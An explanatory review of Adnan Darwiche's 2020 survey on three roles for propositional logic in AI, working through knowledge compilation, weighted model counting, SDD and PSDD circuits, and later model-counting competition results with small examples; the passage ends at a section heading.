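# Adnan Darwiche's "Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI" (2020)

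## What does the paper argue, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) is a 15-page survey by Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He wrote it for the 2020 Symposium on Principles of Database Systems (PODS), a conference on database theory, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 18 April 2020, two months before the conference. The bibliography site dblp lists it as the first of two invited tutorials in *39th PODS 2020*. The survey is about propositional logic, the simplest kind of formal logic, in which every basic statement is either true or false and "and", "or" and "not" join basic statements into larger ones.

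Darwiche describes three uses for this logic in artificial intelligence. The first is computation, where a program solves a hard problem, often one about probabilities, by restating it as a question about a logical formula. The second is learning, where a program estimates a probability distribution from data together with rules that people already know to hold. The third is explaining the decisions of a trained machine learning system and proving facts about its behaviour. All three depend on knowledge compilation, in which a program translates the formula into a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates. The circuit is called "tractable" because its gates are arranged so that questions that were hard to answer about the formula are quick to answer about the circuit.

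The paper reviews about two decades of results, many of them from Darwiche's own group, and contains no new experiment. Darwiche wrote or co-wrote 44 of its 93 references. When Imperial College London announced his talk on the same three roles, the abstract described them as work his group was pursuing. Darwiche is therefore describing a research programme he took part in, which may have influenced his choice of examples.

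### Why Darwiche thinks logic lost ground

Logic entered AI in a different role, which John McCarthy, a founder of the field, proposed in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He had presented the paper at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. A passage from his website, quoted in an online historical bibliography, describes it as probably the first paper on logical AI, meaning AI in which the computer's memory holds its information in the form of logic.

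McCarthy's proposed program, the "advice taker", would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, most likely a part of the predicate calculus, which is richer than propositional logic because it can describe objects, their relations, and "all" or "some" of them. The program would deduce consequences from these sentences and act whenever it deduced an instruction. A person could improve its behaviour by telling it something. McCarthy expected practical gains from this, because statements of fact depend little on the order in which they arrive, and a person can add one without knowing much about what the program already holds. He also considered searching for good behaviour among neural networks, which he called nerve nets, but thought it unpromising. He wrote that very few of the possible networks do anything interesting, and that a small, sensible change in behaviour may correspond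 to no simple change in the network.

Darwiche argues that McCarthy's proposal was so influential that people came to associate logic with one job, representing knowledge of the world and drawing conclusions from it. Textbooks still present that job as the main one. Meanwhile, purely symbolic representations turned out to be brittle in key applications, and learned, numeric representations replaced them. Anyone who identifies logic with McCarthy's use of it will then dismiss logic as a whole. As a result, Darwiche argues, logic has a lower priority in AI research than anyone can rationally justify.

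In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Vaishak Belle of the University of Edinburgh gives an example of why such representations are hard to write. If a program represents the actions of painting a box and pushing it, somebody has to state what pushing changes and also everything it leaves alone, such as the colour of the box. They also have to state the preconditions for pushing, such as that the pusher is strong enough, has free hands and is working under ordinary gravity. The list has no natural end, and a program whose author forgot an item will draw a wrong conclusion or none.

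Darwiche concedes all of this, but he disputes that the trouble with one use of logic counts against logic itself, and he offers the three roles as counterexamples. They work as counterexamples because none of them requires anyone to write down how the world in general behaves. He also judges that research gives logic too little attention, though the paper has no count of publications, grants or courses to support this. Belle supplies some anecdotal support, including a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who compared work on symbols to funding research on gasoline engines. But Belle also lists fields that have continued to use logic, among them automated planning, database theory and the verification of software and hardware. The neglect Darwiche complains of seems to lie mostly in the part of AI that deals with learning.

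Darwiche's remedy is partly technical and partly educational. He considers the need for better compilation programs the main bottleneck. He also thinks AI teaching treats logic, probability and machine learning as either competitors or separate modules, and he would like to see them fused. For that, he wants a generation of researchers who are trained in both classical AI and machine learning and know the history of the field. He regards the shortage of such people as another bottleneck. He takes this demand from his essay "Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?" (*Communications of the ACM*, October 2018), which argued that neural networks had succeeded by fitting functions to data without modelling the world, and that AI needed to combine function fitting with modelling.

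Researchers now call much of the work in this direction "neurosymbolic AI", a term Darwiche's paper doesn't use. De Smet (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, describes it as the integration of learning and reasoning, in particular of neural and logical representations. The technical bottleneck in Darwiche's paper also remains. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, name the amount of computation needed for symbolic inference and learning as one of the two major challenges in the area. Working through a very small formula helps explain why so much computation is needed.

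### One formula and its eight assignments

A Boolean variable is a quantity with two possible values, true and false. Take three of them, describing a building at night: A is true when the alarm is on, G when a guard is on site, and L when the doors are locked. A formula combines variables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨, which allows both) and "not" (¬). Suppose the owner sets two rules. Either the alarm is on or there is a guard, and if the alarm is on, the doors are locked. As a formula:

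(A ∨ G) ∧ (¬A ∨ L)

The second bracket expresses the "if". It is false in one situation only, when the alarm is on and the doors are unlocked.

An assignment gives every variable a value. With three variables there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments. The four that make the formula true are its satisfying assignments.

| A (alarm) | G (guard) | L (locked) | A ∨ G | ¬A ∨ L | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
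| true | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | true | false | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | false | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| false | true | false | true | true | **true** |
| false | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | true | false |

Checking a single row is easy. A program puts in the three values and works outwards from the innermost brackets. The number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

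Computer scientists call a method polynomial-time if the number of steps it needs is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size. Checking a row takes linear time, which means the power is one. If a method takes quadratic time, doubling the input makes it about four times slower, which is usually still bearable. The work of filling in the whole table grows much faster, because a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments and every extra variable doubles the number of rows. Thirty variables give about a billion rows. A hundred give about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

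Checking every row of the table is the crudest way to find out whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, and how many it has. In the example, the second bracket fails whenever A is true and L is false, whatever G is, so a program can discard those two rows without checking them. Good solvers do this on a huge scale and often succeed, but nobody has found a polynomial-time method that works for every formula, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Counting satisfying assignments looks harder than finding one. A single satisfying assignment shows that the formula can be satisfied, and anyone can check it quickly, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof that a formula has exactly four million satisfying assignments.

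### Turning the formula into a better circuit

A Boolean circuit represents a logical formula as a network of gates. The variables are inputs, each "and", "or" or "not" is a gate, and the last gate gives the output. A circuit can send one gate's output to several places, whereas a written formula would have to repeat the sub-expression each time.

Darwiche works with circuits in negation normal form (NNF circuits), in which "not" may apply only to input variables. If the building's owner had phrased the second rule as "never the alarm on with the doors unlocked", the formula would contain ¬(A ∧ ¬L), which applies "not" to the output of an "and" gate. Moving the "not" inwards gives the equivalent formula ¬A ∨ L, which obeys the restriction. The same conversion works on any circuit of these gates, and Darwiche notes that it at most doubles the size. This is because each gate needs at most one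 extra gate, which computes its opposite.

The restriction alone does not make anything easier. The alarm formula as first written is already an NNF circuit, but there is still no direct way to count the settings that make it true. Its first bracket is true for three of the four settings of A and G, and its second for three of the four settings of A and L. Multiplying three by three does not give the total, because both brackets depend on A.

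Compiling the formula means finding an equivalent circuit without this sort of entanglement. Here it takes two steps. If the alarm is on, the first bracket is automatically true and the second comes down to L. If the alarm is off, the second bracket is automatically true and the first comes down to G. So the formula is true in exactly the same cases as:

(A ∧ L) ∨ (¬A ∧ G)

We can now count the assignments without a table. The left half fixes A and L but leaves G free, which gives two assignments. The right half fixes A and G but leaves L free, which gives two more. The halves can't both be true, because one requires the alarm to be on and the other requires it to be off, so the total is 2 + 2 = 4.

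Compiling a formula into a circuit saves little work when the formula has only three variables. With hundreds of variables, it can replace an infeasible count with one pass over the circuit, which can then be reused for further questions. The hard part is now the compiling, which may take very long or produce an enormous circuit.

### Probabilities and decisions

Many of the problems Darwiche wants to solve this way begin with a Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes are variables. Arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly, and they never form a loop. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In Darwiche's first example, the variables are a patient's sex, a medical condition, the results of two tests for the condition, and whether the two results agree.

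In the building example, suppose that arrows run from A (the alarm is on) to G (a guard is on site) and to L (the doors are locked), and that the alarm is on 60% of nights. On those nights, the doors are locked 90% of the time and a guard is on site 20% of the time. When the alarm is off, the doors are locked 30% of the time and a guard is on site 70% of the time. Leaving out an arrow between G and L also assumes that once we know whether the alarm is on, the guard's presence gives no further information about the doors.

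These numbers determine the probability of every row in the table. The row with the alarm on, no guard and locked doors has probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432. The probability that both of the owner's rules hold on a given night is the sum over the four satisfying assignments, 0.108 + 0.432 + 0.084 + 0.196 = 0.82. The compiled formula gives the same result with fewer calculations, by adding 0.6 × 0.9 for the left half to 0.4 × 0.7 for the right.

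A network is a compact way to write down a very large table. Twenty true-or-false variables have 1,048,576 joint assignments, but if one variable has no arrow into it and each of the others has exactly one, 78 numbers are enough to specify the probability of every assignment. This compactness does not by itself make questions easy to answer. The obvious way to find the probability that a single variable is true is still to add up rows of the table, and the number of rows to add doubles with every new variable. This is the counting problem again, with a weight on each row.

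A classifier is a function that takes the features of a case and returns a decision. One of Darwiche's examples takes a loan application and approves or declines it. Engineers usually obtain a classifier by training a neural network, a Bayesian network or a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) on past cases with known answers. Its inner workings are often numeric, but its outward behaviour may still be purely logical. Suppose an insurer gives a building two points for locked doors (L), one for an alarm (A) and one for a guard (G), and offers cover if the total is at least two. It then covers exactly the buildings for which L ∨ (A ∧ G) is true. Every classifier with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no decision matches some Boolean formula in this way, even if it uses arithmetic to reach the decision, so Darwiche can treat trained systems as a new subject for logic.

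## How can hard problems be solved by compiling formulas into circuits?

The first role, computation, depends on a correspondence that Darwiche sets out between four standard questions about Bayesian networks and four about formulas.

### Four questions of increasing difficulty

Solving SAT means deciding whether a formula has any satisfying assignment, and solving MajSat means deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy it. In the other two problems, the variables are split into two groups, Y and Z. Solving E-MajSat means deciding whether some choice of values for Y makes the formula true for most choices of values for Z. Solving MajMajSat means deciding whether most choices of values for Y do so.

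For the alarm formula, (A ∨ G) ∧ (¬A ∨ L), the answer to SAT is yes. The answer to MajSat is no, because exactly half of the assignments, four of eight, satisfy the formula. Let Y contain only L (the doors are locked) and Z contain A and G. With the doors locked, three of the four settings of A and G satisfy the formula, and with the doors unlocked only one does. So the answer is yes for E-MajSat but no for MajMajSat, since one setting of L out of two is not a majority.

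Each question is "complete" for a complexity class, meaning that it belongs to the class and that a program can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. For a problem in PP, the answer is yes when more than half of the candidate proofs pass such a check. NP^PP and PP^PP are defined like NP and PP, except that the checking program may also look up the answer to any PP problem in a single step. Each class in this sequence contains the one before it.

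Darwiche illustrates the matching questions about probabilities with his five-variable medical network.

| Formula question | Class | Network question | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | NP | Most probable explanation (MPE) | Which combination of values for all five variables is the most probable? |
| MajSat | PP | Marginal probability (MAR) | How probable is the condition? |
| E-MajSat | NP^PP | Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | Which combination of sex and condition is the most probable? |
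| MajMajSat | PP^PP | Same-decision probability (SDP) | How likely is it that a decision not to operate will stand once both test results are in? |

The complexity classes apply to yes-or-no versions of the network questions, such as whether any combination has a probability above a given number. MAP is harder than MPE because each candidate combination in MAP requires adding up many rows of the probability table, whereas each candidate in MPE is a single row.

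The same-decision probability, the least familiar of the four, is the probability that a decision will stay the same after further observations. In the medical example, a surgeon operates only if the probability of the condition is above 90%, and at present it is lower. For a case with numbers, suppose a security firm in the building network example acts only if the probability that the alarm is on reaches 90%, and it starts at 60%. If the firm checks the doors and looks for a guard, and finds locked doors and no guard, the probability rises to 0.432 / 0.468, or about 92%, and the decision changes. Each of the other three findings leaves it below 60%. Locked doors with no guard occur on 46.8% of nights, so the same-decision probability is 53.2%. A low value means that the check is worth making.

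### From a probability to a weighted count

The most useful translation in practice turns computing a marginal probability into weighted model counting, where a "model" is a satisfying assignment. Each value of each variable gets a weight, the weight of an assignment is the product of the weights of its values, and the weighted count is the sum of the weights of all satisfying assignments.

Darwiche illustrates the translation with a network of the shape B ← A → C. The building network has the same shape if B stands for the guard and C for the locked doors. The network's ten parameters are probabilities, two for A and four each for B and C. The translation adds a Boolean variable for each parameter and a rule that makes the variable true exactly when the parameter applies.

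| New variable | True exactly when | Weight when true |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | A | 0.6 |
| P₂ | ¬A | 0.4 |
| P₃ | A ∧ B | 0.2 |
| P₄ | A ∧ ¬B | 0.8 |
| P₅ | ¬A ∧ B | 0.7 |
| P₆ | ¬A ∧ ¬B | 0.3 |
| P₇ | A ∧ C | 0.9 |
| P₈ | A ∧ ¬C | 0.1 |
| P₉ | ¬A ∧ C | 0.3 |
| P₁₀ | ¬A ∧ ¬C | 0.7 |

All other weights are 1, including those of A, B and C and those of the new variables when they are false. The formula joins the ten rules with "and". Its 13 variables have 8,192 assignments, but only eight satisfy it, because the values of A, B and C determine the other ten.

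Take the assignment in which A and B are true and C is false. The rules make P₁, P₃ and P₈ true and the other seven new variables false. The weight is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012, which is the network's probability for a night with the alarm on, a guard on site and the doors unlocked. (The paper prints the second rule with an extra "not", as ¬A ⟺ ¬P₂ in the notation used here. This must be a misprint, because it would make P₂ true in this assignment, where the paper itself lists it as false, and the weight would then include a stray factor of 0.4.)

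To find the probability that the doors are locked, a program adds "and C" to the formula and computes the weighted count again. Four assignments remain, with weights 0.108, 0.432, 0.084 and 0.036, which add up to 0.66. The same method works for any event that a formula can express.

Specialised algorithms for Bayesian networks already exist, but according to Darwiche, translating the network into logic gives the best results in certain cases, for example when many of the probabilities are 0 or 1. In the medical network, the results of the two tests determine whether they agree, so the table for the agreement variable contains only 0s and 1s. More refined translations turn such entries into logical rules, which exclude whole groups of assignments before any arithmetic starts.

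### Which circuits answer which questions

Darwiche uses an example about students choosing among four courses: probability (P), logic (L), artificial intelligence (A) and knowledge representation (K). Students must take probability or logic. The AI course requires probability, and knowledge representation requires either AI or logic. As a formula:

(P ∨ L) ∧ (A ⇒ P) ∧ (K ⇒ (A ∨ L))

As in the alarm formula, the brackets share variables, and splitting on two of them, L and K, removes the overlap. If a student takes logic, the first and third rules hold automatically and only A ⇒ P remains. A student who takes knowledge representation without logic must take AI, and therefore probability. A student who takes neither must take probability and may take AI or not. This gives an equivalent circuit with three branches:

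(L ∧ (A ⇒ P)) ∨ (¬L ∧ K ∧ A ∧ P) ∨ (¬L ∧ ¬K ∧ P)

The inputs of each and-gate now share no variables. This property, called decomposability, is enough to solve SAT in time linear in the size of the circuit. A program works up from the circuit's inputs and marks each gate as satisfiable or not. An or-gate is satisfiable if at least one of its inputs is, and an and-gate if all of them are. The rule for and-gates would fail in an ordinary circuit on A ∧ ¬A, where each input is satisfiable but the whole is not. It works here because inputs that share no variables can be satisfied independently.

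Counting also requires determinism, which means that at most one input of any or-gate is true at a time. Otherwise, adding up the counts of the inputs could count the same assignment twice. The three branches satisfy this condition because they require different values of L or K. The remaining or-gate, inside A ⇒ P, becomes deterministic when written as ¬A ∨ (A ∧ P).

Linear-time weighted counting also requires smoothness, which means that all inputs of an or-gate mention the same variables. The first branch doesn't mention K, so a compiler adds the factor (K ∨ ¬K), which is always true. A program can make any circuit of this kind smooth in at most quadratic time. To count satisfying assignments, the program then gives every input of the circuit the value 1, multiplies at and-gates and adds at or-gates. The first branch gives 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, because K is free and three of the four settings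 of A and P satisfy A ⇒ P. The second gives 1, and the third gives 2 because A is free. The total is 9 satisfying assignments out of 16, so the answer to MajSat is yes. For a weighted count, the program replaces the 1s with weights. Darwiche adds that computing the weighted counts for every value of every variable still takes only linear time in total.

E-MajSat and MajMajSat need circuits with more structure, because a program has to count over Z separately for each choice of Y. This structure comes from a "vtree", a binary tree with one variable at each leaf. Each and-gate in the circuit must divide its variables between two inputs the way some node of the tree divides them between its two branches. The course circuit follows a vtree with L and K on the left and P and A on the right.

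It is also a sentential decision diagram (SDD), the type of circuit that Darwiche introduced in 2011. An SDD consists of blocks of the form (p₁ ∧ s₁) ∨ (p₂ ∧ s₂) ∨ … Under any assignment, exactly one of the conditions p₁, p₂, … is true, and the block outputs the value of the matching s. In the example, the conditions are L, ¬L ∧ K and ¬L ∧ ¬K.

Let Y be {L, K} and Z be {A, P}. Each choice of Y leads to one subcircuit over Z, and a program can count the allowed settings in each subcircuit once. If the student takes logic, three of the four settings of A and P are allowed, which is a majority. The other two subcircuits allow only one and two settings. The answer to E-MajSat is yes, because taking logic allows a majority of the settings of Z. The answer to MajMajSat is no, because only the two choices of Y that include logic do so, and two out of four is not a majority. The same method takes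 linear time in a larger SDD if its vtree is "constrained", meaning that it places the variables of Y above those of Z.

### What compiling costs

These times are linear in the size of the finished circuit, and compiling remains the hard part. No compiler is likely to produce small circuits quickly for every formula, because counting would then be quick for every formula too. But a user has to compile the formula only once, even if the weights or the evidence change later.

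Each added property makes more questions easy to answer but tends to make circuits larger. The ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), an older type of circuit that hardware engineers use widely, tests one variable at a time in a fixed order. It is the special case of an SDD in which every left branch of the vtree is a single variable. An SDD can branch on whole formulas, and for some functions it is exponentially smaller than any OBDD.

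The choice of order or vtree can matter as much as the type of circuit. For example, a formula over 20 pairs of switches might be true when both switches of at least one pair are on. An OBDD that tests the switches pair by pair needs 42 nodes. One that tests the first switch of every pair before any of the second ones needs about two million, because it has to record which of the first 20 were on. Darwiche notes that the size of an SDD for the same formula can likewise range from linear to exponential, depending on the vtree.

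Compilers work either bottom-up or top-down. A bottom-up compiler builds a small circuit for each rule and joins them one after another. Joining two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, so the intermediate circuits can become unmanageably large. A top-down compiler picks a variable, tries both values and simplifies what remains. When the remaining formula splits into parts that share no variables, it compiles each part separately, and it stores results for reuse. Each choice of a variable becomes a deterministic or-gate, and each split becomes a decomposable and-gate.

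Compiling offers little benefit for a single counting question, because a program that only counts satisfying assignments can run the same search and discard the circuit. Darwiche cites a 2007 result, which he obtained with Jinbo Huang, that such a program becomes a compiler if it records its search. The case for compiling is even weaker for SAT, and he acknowledges that dedicated SAT solvers remain the best tools for that problem.

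### Better compilers since 2020

Darwiche wrote in 2020 that research on new types of circuit had moved ahead of research on compiling formulas into them. To correct this, he suggested more open-source compilers and regular competitions like those for SAT solvers.

Such a competition was already being planned when Darwiche posted his paper. In *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, Fichte and Hecher (2025) date the idea to October 2019, six months earlier. Fichte, Hecher and Hamiti (2020) report in *The Model Counting Competition 2020* that nine teams entered the first edition and that the winner of the main track solved 75 instances. The home page of the Model Counting Competition (2025) describes the 2025 edition as the sixth.

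For 2021 to 2023, Fichte and Hecher report how many of 100 instances each program solved. SharpSAT-TD is a counter that searches and stores partial results. The other two programs in the table are compilers: d4, by Jean-Marie Lagniez and Pierre Marquis, and Darwiche's c2d, which did not appear in the 2023 results for these two tracks.

| Program | Counting 2021 | Counting 2022 | Counting 2023 | Weighted 2021 | Weighted 2022 | Weighted 2023 |
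|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharpSAT-TD | 78 | 77 | 82 | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| d4 | 51 | 76 | 75 | 80 | 66 | 67 |
| c2d | 29 | 50 | – | 79 | 60 | – |

Readers can compare the figures within a year but not across years, because the organisers changed the instances each time and changed how they selected them after 2021. The weighted results are also weak evidence about real Bayesian networks. Nobody submitted new weighted instances in these three years, so the organisers added generated weights to formulas from other sources.

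SharpSAT-TD surprised the organisers in 2021 by clearly beating the compilers. Its main new feature was a better way to choose which variable to try next, based on a tree-shaped breakdown of the formula. This fits Darwiche's view that algorithms were the weak point, since the improvement required no new type of circuit.

Soos and Meel compared counters on a fixed set of formulas, which is a better measure of progress. In *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* (2025), they report that their program Ganak2 solved 1,121 of 1,600 instances from past competitions within an hour each, compared with 1,032 for the previous best approach. That is steady progress, but 479 instances remained unsolved. Combining programs also helps. In *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024), choosing the best of six leading counters for each formula would have solved 2,106 of 2,262.

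The number of variables in a formula is a poor guide to how hard it is. Fichte and Hecher report that one solved instance in the 2022 competition had 349,990 variables, while half of the unsolved ones had 729 or fewer. *Generation and Prediction of Difficult Model Counting Instances* (2022) describes formulas from the 2021 competition that were built to be difficult. Only three of nine counters solved any of them, and d4, which came third overall, solved none.

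Source code is available for 14 of the 16 programs that Fichte and Hecher list as having competed between 2020 and 2023. The other two, c2d and miniC2D, come from Darwiche's group.

The competition meets only part of Darwiche's request, however. It scores programs only on the number they return, not on whether their circuits are small or can be used to answer harder questions. It therefore gives developers little reason to improve SDD compilers, which matter most for E-MajSat and MajMajSat.

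Work on SDDs has continued outside the competition. At a research meeting in Japan in February 2026, Stefan Szeider presented a new way to choose vtrees, developed with Alexis de Colnet (summarised in Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte, *Model Counting*, 2026). Translating a problem into a formula usually adds auxiliary variables, which earlier methods treated like all the others. The new method first builds a tree from the variables that describe the problem itself, then attaches each auxiliary variable near the ones it depends on. When the task was to colour a grid so that neighbouring cells differ, the method compiled 12 × 12 grids, while the search in an existing SDD package ran out of time at 9 × 9.

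The resulting SDDs were 95% to 99.98% smaller than the circuits c2d produced, even though SDDs must meet stricter conditions. In principle, the less restricted type can always be at least as small, so the difference must come from how well each program searches for a small circuit. But an older method did better when rules spanned a whole row or column of the problem.

Florent Capelli and Stefan Mengel have been studying "tree decision diagrams", which generalize OBDDs by arranging variables in a tree instead of a fixed order. A program can shrink any such diagram to a unique smallest form, which helps keep diagrams small during bottom-up compiling. At the meeting, Capelli, YooJung Choi and Guy Van den Broeck proved that every tree decision diagram has an equivalent SDD that is at most polynomially larger. Tree decision diagrams may therefore be easier to compile into than SDDs, but they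 can't be dramatically more compact.

Tim Hoffmann presented proof systems for counting, in which a counter outputs evidence that a separate program can check. This is useful because bugs are still common in counters, as Marquis and colleagues note. One of the systems uses annotated circuits like those d4 produces. Hoffmann reported that, after moderate changes, it is equivalent to a system with a quite different design, and that both closely match what the leading counters do. If a formula has no short proof in these systems, faster code alone will not make those counters solve it quickly.

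De Colnet described some recent competition counters that go beyond this kind of search by reusing an earlier count when part of a formula is a renamed copy of a part they have already counted. In 2020 Darwiche could write that the search record of every leading counter was a decomposable and deterministic circuit. To represent the records of the newer counters, de Colnet has returned to a family of circuits from 2014 that can express such symmetries directly.

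## How can a model learn from data and from stated rules together?

In Darwiche's second role for logic, a program learns a probability distribution from data, but starts from a circuit that excludes everything people know to be impossible. He uses a type of circuit called a PSDD, which Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues introduced in *Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2014).

### Learning by counting

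Darwiche uses the example of the four courses (L, K, P and A), whose rules allow nine of the 16 combinations. The department also has the enrolment records of 100 students and wants to know how they choose courses.

A program first compiles the rules into the three-branch SDD described earlier. It then gives each or-gate a probability distribution over its inputs, which turns the SDD into a PSDD.

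The circuit's probabilities come from counting students in the data. Of the 100 students, 30 took logic, 10 took knowledge representation without logic and 60 took neither, so the three branches get probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Among the 30 logic students, 24 took knowledge representation (0.8) and 12 took probability (0.4), and three of those 12 took AI (0.25). The second branch needs no further probabilities because the rules determine the other courses. Of the 60 students who took neither logic nor knowledge representation, 54 took AI (0.9). The probability of a combination of courses is the product of the probabilities along its path through the circuit.

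| Courses taken | Students | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6.0% |
| P, A | 54 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54.0% |
| K, P, A | 10 | 0.1 = 10.0% |
| L | 5 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 3.6% |
| L, P | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.8% |
| L, P, A | 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.6% |
| L, K | 13 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 14.4% |
| L, K, P | 8 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 7.2% |
| L, K, P, A | 3 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 2.4% |

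The seven forbidden combinations get probability zero whatever the parameters are, because the circuit has no path for them. The department can use the learned distribution to find out, for example, how students meet the prerequisite for knowledge representation. Of all students, 24% take knowledge representation with logic and 12.4% take it with AI (2.4% take all three).

Kisa and colleagues prove that these ratios are the only parameters that maximize the probability of the observed data. A program can compute them in a single pass through the records, taking time linear in the size of the circuit for each record. This requires complete data, in which every record has a value for every variable. If some records omit whether a student took knowledge representation, the program has to repeatedly alternate between estimating the missing values and estimating the parameters.

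In the sixth row of the table, the combination of logic, probability and AI without knowledge representation gets 0.6%, although nobody took it. This happens because the circuit's structure implies that, among logic students, taking knowledge representation has no bearing on the choice of probability or AI. In the records, 11 of the 24 logic students who took knowledge representation also took probability, compared with one of the other six, but the PSDD uses 40% for both groups. This assumption comes from the vtree, not from the department's rules. *Learning the Structure of Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Liang, Bekker and Van den Broeck, 2017) presents a method that also learns the structure from data while still satisfying the rules.

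A learner without the rules can't distinguish an impossible combination from one that hasn't occurred yet. The simplest such model treats the four courses as independent. In these records, 30% of students took logic, 34% knowledge representation, 82% probability and 67% AI, and multiplying these shares assigns about 23% of the probability to forbidden combinations. A Bayesian network can do better because a zero in one of its probability tables can express a rule. But the arrows have to connect the right variables, and with many rules the network becomes so densely connected that questions about it are too hard to answer.

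How much the rules help is harder to say. Kisa and colleagues compared PSDDs with four other kinds of learned model on 20 standard datasets, and on most of them the PSDDs gave the test examples a far higher probability. But the datasets came without rules, so the team ruled out every combination that appeared in neither the training data nor the test data. This gave the PSDDs information about the test examples that the other models lacked. The team acknowledges that the experiment is unusual, and it is better read as an illustration of how much perfect rules could help. Even with this advantage, PSDDs did slightly worse than the best competitor on the two datasets with the fewest variables.

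### Rankings and routes

The same method works for objects that do not look like lists of yes-or-no answers. To describe a ranking of three items, a program can use nine variables, one for each statement of the form "item 2 is in first place". Six rules require every item to have exactly one place and every place to have exactly one item. Of the 512 assignments, only six satisfy the rules, one for each possible ranking. With ten items, there are 100 variables and about 10³⁰ assignments, but only 3,628,800 rankings. *Tractable Learning for Structured Probability Spaces*, by Choi, Van den Broeck and Darwiche, used this encoding to learn people's preferences. According to Darwiche, the results were competitive with some methods designed only for rankings.

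For routes, each stretch of road has a variable that is true if the route uses it. Most assignments describe scattered pieces of road, so the rules require the pieces to form one connected path and can also forbid loops. Each trip recorded by a GPS device is then one satisfying assignment, and the program learns from these trips the same way it learned from the student data.

A circuit for all the routes in a large city would be enormous, so Choi, Shen and Darwiche (2017), in *Tractability in Structured Probability Spaces*, divided the map into regions, and the regions into smaller ones. In Darwiche's example, the west side of Los Angeles has four regions, including Culver City and Venice, and six roads connecting them. Once we know which of these roads a driver used to enter and leave Culver City, the route inside it no longer depends on the route elsewhere.

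But the crossing roads also determine which inner routes are possible. A driver who enters Culver City by the third crossing road and leaves by the fourth needs a path between those two points. Shen, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *Conditional PSDDs*, designed a circuit for rules of this kind. In this circuit, an SDD takes the crossing roads as input and selects a PSDD for the inner streets. Crossings that lead to the same distribution can share a PSDD, which saves space. A program can learn each region's circuit separately by counting, then multiply the circuits into one PSDD for the whole map.

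### San Francisco

Darwiche's main evidence that this works at a realistic size is a map of San Francisco with 10,500 edges (stretches of road), which became a PSDD with about 8.9 million edges (connections between gates). He writes that the parameters came from GPS data and that the resulting distribution was used for several tasks. But the paper he cites, *Structured Bayesian Networks* (Shen, Goyanka and colleagues, 2019), used its largest map for a speed test with random parameters, and smaller maps for the experiments with GPS data.

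In the speed test, compiling the largest map took almost three and a half hours on average. Finding the most probable route between two points then took 60 seconds, compared with 607 seconds for a standard algorithm that doesn't compile, so compiling saves time overall after about 23 searches. On the smallest map, with 910 edges, compiling took 47 seconds and made each search about three times as fast as the standard algorithm.

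The first GPS experiment used this smallest map. The team trained the circuit on 8,196 taxi trips and tested it on 128 others. For each test trip, the circuit predicted the second half of the route from the start, the destination and the first half. One version of the circuit divided the map into regions at random, and another grouped places that the same trips often connected. The predicted trip length was off by an average of 14.7% with the random regions and 7.6% with the grouped ones. This shows that a good division matters, but the experiment didn't compare PSDDs with other methods of predicting routes.

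The second experiment, on a map of about 5,300 edges, does make such a comparison. The program had to decide whether routes came from real taxi trips in 2008 or from Google Maps suggestions for the same journeys. It received between one and 60 routes at a time, all from the same source. Its accuracy approached 100% as it received more routes at a time, and it did better than two standard classifiers that treated each stretch of road as a separate feature.

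### Wrong rules, missing rules and large circuits

Data can't correct a wrong rule in a PSDD, because anything the rule forbids has probability zero whatever the data. If the department sometimes waives the probability requirement for AI, the model still gives a student with a waiver probability zero. In the San Francisco work, Shen and colleagues kept the circuit small by assuming that no route enters the same region twice. Real drivers often re-enter a region, for example when a road runs along a boundary. Of the 128 test trips, 59 broke the rule and so had probability zero with the random division of the map, and 41 did even with the better division.

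The team cut such trips into pieces that each obeyed the rule and learned from the pieces. This makes the data usable, but the model still treats the whole trip as impossible. A more general remedy is to turn the rule into a penalty, as some of the neural methods described below do. Darwiche (2022), in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, also points to "testing" circuits, whose parameters depend on the input. These can compensate for some mistakes in the model the circuit was compiled from, though full recovery is possible only under certain conditions.

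Somebody also has to supply the rules. This is easy in Darwiche's examples, because a department has already written down its prerequisites and the rules for a ranking follow from the definition of a ranking. Kisa and colleagues suggest that, in a tightly constrained domain with enough data, a program could treat anything that never occurs in the data as forbidden. Nobody would then have to write the rules, but the program would also treat every rare case missing from the data as impossible.

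Of the objections, circuit size has the best answer, at least for maps. If every region splits into exactly two smaller ones, Shen and colleagues prove that the size of the PSDD is at most proportional to t × n² × (m + k). Here t is the number of regions at all levels, n is the largest number of roads leading into any region, m is the size of the largest circuit for an undivided region, and k is the largest number of roads that the map assigns to any one region. The assumption that drivers never re-enter a region excluded a third of the test trips, but it also keeps the circuit small. The factor is n² because a driver under this assumption uses at most two of the roads leading into any region.

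### Connecting circuits to neural networks

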